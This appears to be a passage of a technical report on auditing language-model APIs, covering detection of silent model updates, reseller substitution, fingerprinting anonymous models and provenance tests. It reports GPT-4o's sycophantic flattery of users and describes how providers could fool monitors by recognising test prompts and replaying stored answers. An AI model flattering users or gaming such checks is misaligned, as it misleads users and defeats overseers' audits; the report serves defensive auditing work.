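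Chauvin and colleagues find border inputs by sending at least a thousand one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 baseline answers to each of five such prompts, then send each prompt three times in every later check. The test statistic is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's frequency. If a prompt used to give "A" and "B" equally often and now gives only "A", the distance is (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

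The table shows the cost of hourly monitoring for a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

| Method | What the API must return | Yearly cost | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | Text | $332 | 0.878 |
| MMD on 25 prompts | Text | $146 | 0.670 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.915 |
| Border inputs | One token of text | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The border-input figure isn't strictly comparable with the others because it comes from a later version of the benchmark, which has nine models and some smaller changes. In that version, MMD at temperature zero reached 0.88 for $67 a year. The prices also cover different amounts of data. The $0.14 price covers one request an hour, so collecting ten new answers takes ten hours, while the $2.20 price covers a complete check of 15 requests every hour.

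An AUC of 0.9 overstates how useful a test is for continuous monitoring, because AUC averages the detection rate over all possible false-alarm rates, and most of those are far too high to use on hundreds of endpoints every day.

### Changes found in commercial services

Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, and none occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

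They asked some of the providers whether the changes were real. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, the 37 can only be counted as abrupt shifts in the outputs, not as model replacements.

The border-input study monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two other changes may be related to another redirection in the same changelog, although they occurred at other providers.

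### Setting thresholds for many endpoints

A regulator that checks 200 endpoints once a day runs 73,000 tests a year. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 730 false alarms. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm on a given day below 5%, each test needs a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 200, or 0.00025. That still allows about 18 false alarms a year.

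Reducing false alarms to one a year requires a p-value threshold of 1 ÷ 73,000, or about 0.000014. With ten old and ten new answers, the smallest p-value the permutation test can give is 2 ÷ 184,756, or about 0.000011. In the colour example, only a change from ten "blue" to ten "red" would raise an alarm. Using a strict threshold therefore requires collecting more answers from every endpoint every day, most of them from models that haven't changed.

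Testing in two stages takes fewer queries. The regulator screens every endpoint at a 1% false-alarm rate, which produces about two false alarms a day, and retests only the flagged endpoints with a larger fresh sample at a 0.1% rate. If the errors at the two stages are independent, the expected number of false alarms is 73,000 × 0.01 × 0.001, or about 0.7 a year. The retest should use a part of the baseline that the screening test has not used, because an unrepresentative baseline sample would otherwise cause the same false alarm at both stages.

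Daily repetition also makes up for a weak test. If a screening test catches half of all changes on any one day and its misses are independent, it would miss a lasting change seven days in a row less than 1% of the time.

Both monitoring studies used stricter rules of thumb. For log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the previous 24. They reported a change only if the difference exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A difference of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this rule misses most small updates.

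For border inputs, a change counted only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. A single day's result would be too unreliable. If two answers are evenly tied, three requests to one prompt return the same answer a quarter of the time by chance, and this happens for all five prompts in about one check in 1,024. Across 53 endpoints checked daily, that would be about 19 false alarms a year. The four-day rule misses any change that the provider reverses sooner.

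### Harmless causes of drift

Servers process many requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the chips round numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different log probabilities at busy and quiet times. Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly for two weeks, and the log probabilities fluctuated around a steady average. Successive requests may also reach different types of chip. Cai and colleagues audited Together AI and found that even honest deployments of the same model can differ enough to fail an MMD test.

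Ordinary permutation tests underestimate this kind of variation because they treat all answers as interchangeable, even those from the same busy hour. Shuffling whole hours or days between the two groups is safer than shuffling individual answers.

The text around the prompt can also change. The standard template for Meta's Llama 3.1 models inserts the current date, and Gao and colleagues report that Together AI had started using it by October 2024. From then on, the model received different text each day even if the customer sent the same prompt. On another provider, Chutes, the words a model returned changed while the probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

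A provider may also update its regions one at a time. Monitors in Frankfurt and Virginia could then get different results for days, and a monitor whose requests move between regions could record several changes when there was only one. Sending every request from the same place helps, though the provider may still route some to other regions.

Monitoring several models from the same provider helps distinguish a model update from a change in the software or hardware that runs the model. If the outputs of five unrelated models shift in the same hour, the provider has probably changed its software or hardware. If only one model's outputs shift, an update to that model is more likely. Neither pattern shows whether the model's capabilities changed, which requires a separate test.

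### Hidden log probabilities and special treatment of tests

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that only 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints they could reach, or 23%, returned log probabilities. Providers can also refuse requests for very short outputs. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. At GPT-4.1's price, 16 tokens an hour would still cost less than $2 a year.

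Border inputs work on more endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched, but they had selected cheap endpoints, so the figure is weak evidence about the most expensive models. Models that reason at length before answering are harder to monitor, because the first visible word may come after thousands of hidden tokens. At two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock, the API hid the reasoning and the method failed.

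A provider could recognise a monitor's requests and keep answering them with the old model. A one-letter prompt that arrives every hour is easy to recognise. It could also store the old model's log probabilities for short prompts and replay them. Both methods are technically easy for a handful of known prompts, but storing answers to every possible prompt would take too much memory. The 2025 study argues that being caught doing this would damage a provider's reputation more than the undisclosed update would.

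A provider could hide a change by recognizing a monitor's test prompts and replaying stored answers from the old model. Monitors can make this harder by recording a baseline for some prompts and then using them only to confirm an alarm or run an occasional surprise check. They can also send realistic prompts from ordinary customer accounts, if the provider's terms of service allow it. Replayed answers may be detectable because log probabilities from a running model usually fluctuate. Values that match to the last digit for weeks suggest a stored answer, but they don't prove it, because some software removes the fluctuation.

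### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that day that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality", as Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported. OpenAI's release notes of 25 April mention better problem-solving in science and mathematics, changes to when the model saves memories, and "subtle changes to the way it responds".

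The update was public, but users were not told that the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI says it had not recognised the problem before launch. Some of its expert testers had felt the behaviour was slightly off, but its automated tests gave good results, and none of those tests measured sycophancy.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April from user feedback and internal signals. OpenAI does not say which came first. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. On 29 April, Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update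 after complaints about tone* (2025). Public confirmation came about four days after the update had finished rolling out.

In its 2 May account, OpenAI concedes that its release notes lacked detail. It also says it "didn't proactively announce" the update because it expected the changes to be subtle, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's post.

Monitoring the API would probably not have detected any of this because, according to Neowin, the new version was not yet available there. Tests on ChatGPT could have recorded three changes in five days: a new model, a new system prompt and the return of the old model. They would not have identified the flattery unless they included prompts designed to elicit it, such as a request for an opinion on a bad business plan.

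### Anthropic's quality problems, 2025 and 2026

In 2025, bugs reduced the quality of some answers from Anthropic's API. According to the company's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), one bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August, and its effect grew from 29 August. Another affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Opus 3. The company fixed both in early September.

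Users complained first, and Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic opened an investigation in early September and publicly confirmed the two bugs on 9 September, five weeks after the first began. On 17 September it published a full explanation, attributing the problems to three infrastructure faults, including one that sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025).

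At its peak, the fault affected only 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, which made it hard to detect by comparing averages. With that share of answers coming from a faulty server, the average log probability moves by only 16% of the difference between a faulty server and a good one. The MMD is a squared distance, so it falls to 0.16², or about 2.6%, of its full value. A monitor can do better by also looking for individual answers that never appeared in the baseline. Ten requests would have had an 83% chance of including at least one faulty answer at the peak, but only about a 10% chance if the fault had affected 1% of requests.

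In 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained about its quality for about six weeks. According to Fortune (2026), the company first attributed the problems to changes already listed in its public changelog. On 23 April it published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which identified three causes. On 4 March Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and had told users so in the product. On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, and one of its tests later showed that this reduced performance by 3%. The full explanation came 50 days after the first change, and Anthropic said users' reports had allowed it to find the faults.

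The weights and the API had not changed, so a test of the API would have found nothing. An outsider would have had to run fixed programming tasks through Claude Code. Even those tests could have missed the 26 March bug unless they included a pause of more than an hour, because the bug affected only sessions that had been idle that long.

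## Identifying which model a service is running

Monitoring an endpoint can show that its model has changed, but not which model it runs now or whether it ever ran the advertised one. If a service claims to run a particular model, an outsider can compare its answers with those from a reference, such as a trusted copy or the developer's own API. If the service gives no name or an unfamiliar one, the outsider has to match its answers against a library of known models, which is harder.

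Resellers have the clearest motive to misstate which model they run, because they can charge for an expensive model and run a cheap one. They may replace only some of the answers, which makes the substitution harder to detect. Honest providers also complicate the test, because they choose their own temperature, add system prompts and penalise repeated words, all of which change the answers and usually go undocumented.

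### Ranking answers against a local copy

If a developer has published a model's weights, a tester can run a genuine copy. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use the copy in five steps:

1. Send 100 ordinary prompts, taken from real conversations, to the service once each.
2. Have the local copy answer each prompt 100 times.
3. Score every answer. At each position the local copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. An answer made up entirely of the copy's first choices scores 0.
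4. For each prompt, calculate the share of local answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
5. Test whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones, so the shares spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

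ω² = 1 ÷ 12n + the sum, over all n prompts, of ((2i − 1) ÷ 2n − the i-th smallest share)²

With four prompts and shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the statistic is 0.023. With shares of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, it is 0.61. Shares this high mean that nearly all the service's answers are unusual for the local copy. Chance alone produces a value above 0.46 less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues measured the average detection rate across every possible mixture of genuine and substituted answers. It was 86% to 90% when the provider added a hidden prompt to disable the model's safety training, and 39% to 64% when it quantised the weights to 4 bits. For 8-bit weights it was 5% to 13%, little better than the 5% false-alarm rate.

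The rank test tolerates trivial formatting differences better than maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the comparison of whole answers used to detect silent changes. When one provider's API left out the space at the start of each answer, MMD flagged the API in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19%. After the researchers restored the space, MMD flagged it in only 21%.

### Looking for individual answers that don't fit

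The rank test assumes that the tester knows the provider's settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, drops this assumption. An unusual temperature or system prompt shifts all of an honest provider's answers together, while a provider that secretly uses a different model for one request in ten produces a few answers that individually look wrong.

The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts once each and has a local copy of the claimed model score every answer by its surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the copy gives to each token, added up over the answer:

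Score = (surprisal of the answer − surprisal expected of the copy's own choices) ÷ standard deviation

An answer with a surprisal of 41 scores 3.5 if the expected surprisal under the copy is 20 and the standard deviation is 6. The tester finds the temperature at which the 200 scores sum to roughly zero, which removes any shift common to the whole batch. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3.

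If scores followed a normal distribution, 200 honest answers would produce a count of about 0.3, but real settings produce more. The researchers therefore ran the copy under 16 to 19 configurations that honest providers use and set the alarm threshold between 5 and 8 answers, high enough to accommodate all of them. When they left out the settings that penalise repetition, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint 27% of the time.

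The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the model they advertised. The table shows how often the test caught a provider that advertised Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B but answered 10% of requests with something else.

| Model that replaced it | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
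| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an older relative of a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows show the same model served by different providers, so how easily a substitute can be detected depends on the provider as well as the model. The test also flagged an endpoint that openly added its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The test counts reduced-precision weights as honest, so a customer who objects to quantisation needs a different test.

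### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Nobody outside the developers has the weights of Claude or GPT, so neither test can check a reseller that claims to offer these models. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) needs only the developer's official API as a reference.

Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting (KBF) uses questions that a model answers consistently, though sometimes wrongly, and that other models often answer differently. These questions are moderately obscure, because most models answer common questions alike and any one model answers very obscure questions inconsistently. Fang and colleagues have the official API propose obscure facts with numerical answers, then ask it about each fact again under varied settings and keep the questions with stable answers. This left between 105 and 681 questions per model. They then ask all of these questions once more to measure how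 often the genuine model contradicts itself.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the method kept 224 questions, and the official API gave inconsistent answers to about three of them (1.3%). Because an estimate based on so few mismatches is imprecise, the method uses the upper 99% confidence limit, about 4.4%. The test then flags a reseller at the 5% significance level only if at least 16 of its answers (7.1%) are mismatches.

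Fang and colleagues tried 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price tier, and the test caught all of them. It raised no false alarms on 16 genuine endpoints or in 28 further checks of genuine endpoints in September 2026. With only 44 checks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

Partial substitution is harder to detect. Even when the tester ran the questions twice, a simulated reseller had to replace 15% to 34% of requests with a budget model, or 22% to 55% with one of the same class, before the test caught it 95% of the time. The test also can't detect a developer quietly changing its own model, because it uses the developer's API as the reference.

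| | Rank-based uniformity test | API-TAIL | Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference needed | Published weights | Published weights | Developer's official API |
| Size of one audit | 100 answers, plus 10,000 from the local copy | 200 answers | 105 to 681 short questions, up to ten per request |
| Cost of one audit | Not reported | Under $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes on one chip | Up to $0.67, after preparing the questions |
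| False alarms | Set at 5% if settings match | At most 6.9% per honest endpoint | None in 44 checks |
| 10% of answers replaced | None caught in API-TAIL's tests | 0% to 100% caught, median 99% | Below the 15% or more needed for reliable detection |
| Main weakness | Unknown provider settings, 8-bit weights | Previous release of the same model, added system prompts | A reseller that recognises the questions |

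Researchers tested their own methods in these comparisons, and neither of the two 2026 studies tested the other's method. The competing methods did badly in both studies. For instance, when Fang and colleagues varied the system prompt and temperature, MMD wrongly flagged 29 of 30 genuine endpoints.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes another method, in which an auditor prompts a service for random output, because each model's output is biased in its own way. The auditor runs a pilot to predict how many queries the audit will need, then estimates what share of requests the provider has diverted to another model. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the method wrongly flagged 4 of 16 genuine endpoints.

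### Matching against a library of known models

A tester who has no claim to check about which model is running needs a fingerprint library. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes the approach as finding a small set of questions that different models answer in stable and distinctive ways. The library holds every available model's answers to those questions, and software matches the unknown model's answers against them. The best-known example, LLMmap, sends eight questions and uses a trained classifier to identify the model's version, according to *Say Shibboleth* (2026).

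A classifier that must always choose from its library will confidently misidentify any model outside it. The remedy is to let it answer "unknown" when nothing matches closely enough. *CAPTA* (2026), a method for identifying the models behind AI agents, has this option. With 20 models in the library and five left out, it labelled the absent models "unknown" 89.9% of the time and correctly named the others 94.7% of the time. A stricter matching rule would catch more of the unknown models but reject more of the known ones.

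The ability to return "unknown" matters most for anonymous listings, because they are often unreleased models that can't be in anyone's library of known models. "Unknown" is then the correct result, and it is more useful to ask which model family the listing resembles.

Asking a model its name gives much weaker evidence. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, by Cai and colleagues, found that models usually identified their family and developer correctly, but gave the correct size or precision less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling a Gemma, Mistral or Qwen model that it was Meta's LLaMA usually changed its answer. A model can also give the wrong name without such a prompt if its training data included another model's answers.

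### What audits of resellers have found

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell leading models, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of which had already been accepted by conferences or journals. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services.

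The researchers tested three of the services, with eight models on each. LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a different model from the one advertised, and another three (12.5%) to the right model but with unusually large deviations. In a separate trial where the researchers knew the correct answers, LLMmap was 96% accurate and MMD was 88.3% accurate. On the shadow APIs, they agreed in 74% of comparisons.

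Some of the 11 mismatches are probably not fraud. In four of them, LLMmap identified a newer or more expensive model from the same family, such as GPT-5 for an endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini, and a reseller has little reason to give customers more than they paid for. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but their scores in a mathematics competition fell only moderately, so LLMmap's library probably didn't contain the model they were running. Fang and colleagues also found that LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 genuine endpoints.

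Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but about 37% through each of three shadow APIs (unofficial resellers). The fingerprinting tool LLMmap had matched all three to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A matching fingerprint therefore doesn't show that customers are getting the model's full capability, so a check on a reseller should include questions with known answers.

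Fang and colleagues' audit covered 28 endpoints on six resale platforms and flagged seven, when the test's 5% threshold would produce one or two by chance. Six of the seven claimed to be Claude models. The strongest evidence comes from seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The test flagged the cheaper version on five platforms but the more expensive version on only one. Differences in a platform's own software would probably affect both versions, so the pattern suggests substitution but doesn't prove it.

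### How outsiders identified Ox Alpha

On 20 August 2026 a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on the gateway OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* listing describes a provider "who has chosen to remain anonymous during this preview". Within about a day, developers had linked the model to Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.

The evidence linking Ox Alpha to Zhipu came mostly from the software around the model. 张's *智谱“认领”神秘AI模型Ox Alpha“牛来”，使用量已达DeepSeek两倍以上* describes an analysis that compared the token counts of Ox Alpha and an existing Zhipu model on the same videos. The counts matched every time, even when the videos' length, resolution and number of sampled frames varied. Ox Alpha also shared a tokenizer pattern and an unusual error code, 1210, with Zhipu's models. Two unrelated companies would be unlikely to make all the same choices.

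DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM* reached the same answer using a different method. Its analysts asked the model how many words the previous message contained, and the model's visible reasoning repeated its hidden system prompt, which instructed it to call itself "ox-alpha" and nothing else. They then used a file-compression program to measure the similarity between texts. Two texts that share many phrases take up less space when compressed together, so the amount of space saved indicates how similar they are.

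凤凰网's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测* (2026) reported on 24 August that GLM was the most popular guess for the identity of Ox Alpha, but that Zhipu had not confirmed it. Zhipu confirmed it two days later and then released the model's weights as GLM-5.3-Flash, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

Many people had guessed wrongly in the meantime. Сизов (2026) recounts in *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha* that the technology site Wccftech first pointed to GLM, then added an update suggesting an unreleased Microsoft model. A Reddit post argued that the model could not be Chinese, and DEJAN's analysts say that cryptic posts by Google employees led many people to expect a Gemini model. The wrong guesses DEJAN describes were based on hints about who was behind the model, while the correct one came from measurements that anyone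 could repeat.

Zhipu had already tested GLM-5 anonymously as Pony Alpha, which gave investigators something to compare, but they have less evidence to use with a newcomer. When another anonymous model, Union Alpha, appeared on 16 September, some users thought its style resembled GPT and others took it for a GLM model, according to 华尔街见闻's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭！上线首日跑掉20亿Token，部分网友实测称性能直逼 Astra*. One group that ran 157 tests on it declined to name a developer and dismissed the community's fingerprinting as rumour.

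Identifying the developer can matter legally. Publicly listing a model makes it available to third parties, so a developer that anonymously listed a model above California's 10^26 threshold would probably have to publish a transparency report by the time it listed the model. Nobody could enforce that requirement without knowing who the developer was.

### Evasion, and the limits of testing text

Answering only some queries with a substitute model is the easiest way for a provider to evade an audit, but it limits the savings. If the substitute costs a quarter as much to run, replacing 10% of answers cuts the provider's computing cost by only 7.5%. Replacing more answers saves more but makes the substitution easier to detect.

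A provider could also use a second model to reword every answer. This could hide the style of an anonymous model, but it takes extra computing and does little to support a false claim about which model is running, because the reworded answers would not be typical of the claimed model either. Rewording leaves numerical answers to factual questions unchanged, so it should have little effect on knowledge-boundary fingerprinting.

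As with silent changes, the most serious threat is a provider that recognises test queries and sends only those to the genuine model. LLMmap's questions are easy to recognise because they are fixed. The rank test and API-TAIL use ordinary prompts instead. Fang and colleagues' method can generate new questions for each audit, and they have also reworded these as natural questions without losing accuracy. These measures don't guarantee that test queries will go unrecognised. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knows how it works, and Fang and colleagues say theirs isn't secure against a provider that recognises every question.

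*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that no software test available to users can reliably expose a determined provider. Cai and colleagues tried the tests that use only text and found a way around each:

- Classifiers trained on writing style were right about half the time, no better than guessing, when the substitute was a quantised version of the same model.
- MMD's detection rate fell to about its 5% false-alarm rate when the provider replaced only 20% of answers with those of a quantised model.
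- Benchmark scores barely changed under quantisation, and a provider that hides its temperature setting can blame that for a lower score.

The 2026 tests have weakened part of this argument, since API-TAIL detects many 10% mixtures despite hidden settings. But it works only on models with published weights, and it still misses some substitutes that closely resemble the claimed model. More seriously, a provider that recognises testers can pass any test. A passed test therefore shows only that the tester received the right model, though a failed one can be good evidence against the provider.

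Log probabilities would give a stronger signal, but only if the provider returns them. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that can certify which software and weights are running. In their test, using one reduced a busy server's total output by less than 3%. But the provider has to install it, so it doesn't help when the provider refuses to cooperate.

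## Testing whether one model was built from another

A model with its own name may be a modified copy of somebody else's. Tests that compare a service with an exact copy of a known model can miss this, because the modification changes the answers. A provenance test is designed to check whether one model derives from another, even if it has been modified.

Developers can build one model from another in two main ways. They can modify existing weights by training them further (fine-tuning), merging several models, or removing parts of one (pruning). They can also train a new model on another model's outputs (distillation), which doesn't require access to the other model's weights.

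Evidence that one model was built from another can reveal an undeclared deployment. After a model called Miqu-70B leaked online in January 2024, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said Mistral had retrained it from Meta's Llama 2 to serve a few early customers. Such evidence can also explain an unexpected capability. A fine-tuned model starts with most of its parent's abilities, so a small firm can offer a model that it lacks the chips and electricity to train from scratch.

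Legal duties can also depend on whether one model was built from another. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

### Comparing two sets of weights

Matching architectures and tokenisers are weak evidence of copying, because developers openly reuse both. At least six separately trained model families share the exact architecture of Meta's Llama-7B. A different tokeniser doesn't rule out copying, since a developer can replace the original tokeniser and keep the rest of the model.

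The weights provide much better evidence. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units called neurons, and their order is arbitrary because training starts from random numbers. Further training usually leaves each neuron in its place, so neuron 17 of a fine-tuned model still resembles neuron 17 of its parent. In an unrelated model, the closest match could be anywhere in the layer.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a test:

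1. In each layer, pair the neurons of the two models so that the total similarity of the pairs is as high as possible.
2. Measure how closely the paired positions agree, using the rank correlation 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)), where n is the number of neurons.
3. Convert each layer's correlation into a p-value and combine the layers.

If neurons 1 to 4 in one model's four-neuron layer pair with neurons 1, 2, 4 and 3 in the other's, the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 60, or 0.8. If they pair with neurons 3, 1, 4 and 2, it is 0. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so even a small correlation is statistically significant. The p-values are exact as long as the training method treated all neurons alike.

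Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture and detected all 69 related pairs. One of the models was Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens. Their test also confirmed that Miqu-70B comes from Llama 2. Shared training data did not cause false alarms when they compared two models trained on the same data from different random starts. The p-values were between 0.12 and 0.82.

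Reordering a model's neurons defeats this test without changing the model's answers. A second version works despite reordering and across different architectures, although its p-values are no longer exact. It gave results near zero for every related pair, even after the researchers retrained a whole layer from scratch.

Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, measures how far modifications move a model from its original, on a scale from 0 (equivalent) to about 1.57 (unrelated):

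| Modification | Distance from the original |
|---|---|
| Storing the weights in 8 bits | 0.02 |
| Equal merge of two versions of a model | 0.14 to 0.15 from each |
| Storing the weights in 4 bits | 0.26 |
| Storing the weights in 3 bits | 0.53 |
| Merge that discards 90% of each version's changes | 0.77 to 0.81 from each |
| Pruning followed by long distillation (Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 1B) | 1.565 |

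On a benchmark of 60 related and 90 unrelated model pairs, Ritch's method detected 96.7% of the related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. One of the two pairs it missed included the pruned Llama model in the table, whose origin Zhu and colleagues did trace, layer by layer. Ritch believes the benchmark mislabels the other pair.

Pruning also makes simpler methods less reliable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that PCS, a common weight fingerprint, showed almost no similarity after pruning. *AttnDiff* (2026) instead compares how models distribute their attention over a text, and its similarity scores stayed above 0.98 for every pruned model tested. An investigator who gets a negative result from one method should therefore try a different kind.

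None of the weight tests is meant to detect distillation. A distilled model starts from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent. Thakur and Khoury (2026) use this difference in *Training Leaves Traces*. On small networks and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, their score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from distilled and independent models.

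### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parts. Huawei said it had trained the model on its own Ascend chips. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had converted Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B into a mixture-of-experts model and continued training it.

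*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares models by the standard deviation of the numbers in their attention matrices. Each layer has four of these matrices, known as Q, K, V and O, so each model has four curves showing how the standard deviation changes from layer to layer. The researchers correlated the curves of different models. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

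The statistic also gave similar results for known derivatives and their parent models. Nvidia's Nemotron had nearly the same curves as the Llama model it came from. Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had openly made by converting a smaller Qwen model, also kept its parent's pattern.

On 5 July, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which develops Pangu, denied that it had built the model by further training another company's model (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab acknowledged using other open-source code and said it had done so in line with the relevant standards (Yicai, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). Some of Pangu's published code files carried Alibaba copyright notices, which shows that Huawei reused code but doesn't establish whether it reused weights.

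The method has serious weaknesses. It reduces millions of weights to one number per matrix, and two curves that change smoothly with depth can correlate strongly by chance. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, and its figures show correlations of up to 0.9 between different Qwen models. People who reran the calculation reported scores of 0.84 to 0.87 for pairs involving Baichuan2-13B, a model from another Chinese company. The paper also gives Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another.

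Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, later tested the statistic alongside others on a wider set of models. Scores for independently trained models overlapped substantially with scores for models from the same series, with no clean separation near 0.92. Models fine-tuned from a shared base did score high. Pangu's score is therefore consistent with copying, but an innocent explanation remains possible.

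Within days, an anonymous author who claimed to work on Pangu posted an account on GitHub. It mostly concerned an earlier Pangu model with 135 billion parameters. The author alleged that another team had made that model by continuing to train Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B, and that its code still used Qwen's class names. The evidence about Pangu Pro MoE was weaker, because the author was repeating colleagues' claims that the team had tried to remove traces of Qwen. The allegations are unverified, and only someone with access to Huawei's internal code could check the class names.

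The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub but was still available in a web archive. Pangu's weights are public, so researchers can apply stronger tests. Both Ritch's method and the second test by Zhu and colleagues work on mixture-of-experts models. When Ritch assembled such a model from fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen model, it scored no more than 0.047.

### Testing with queries only

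If a developer keeps its weights private, an outsider can compare answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same short prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models. They choose prompts without an obvious next word, and record only the first token of each answer:

Agreement = number of prompts on which two models give the same token ÷ number of prompts

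The suspect counts as derived only if it agrees with the parent significantly more than with every control. A z-test makes each comparison:

z = (agreement with parent − agreement with control) ÷ √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ number of prompts)

Here p is the average of the two agreement figures. Because the test makes several comparisons, it uses a variant of the Bonferroni correction. With ten controls and an overall risk of 5%, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 10, the next below 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

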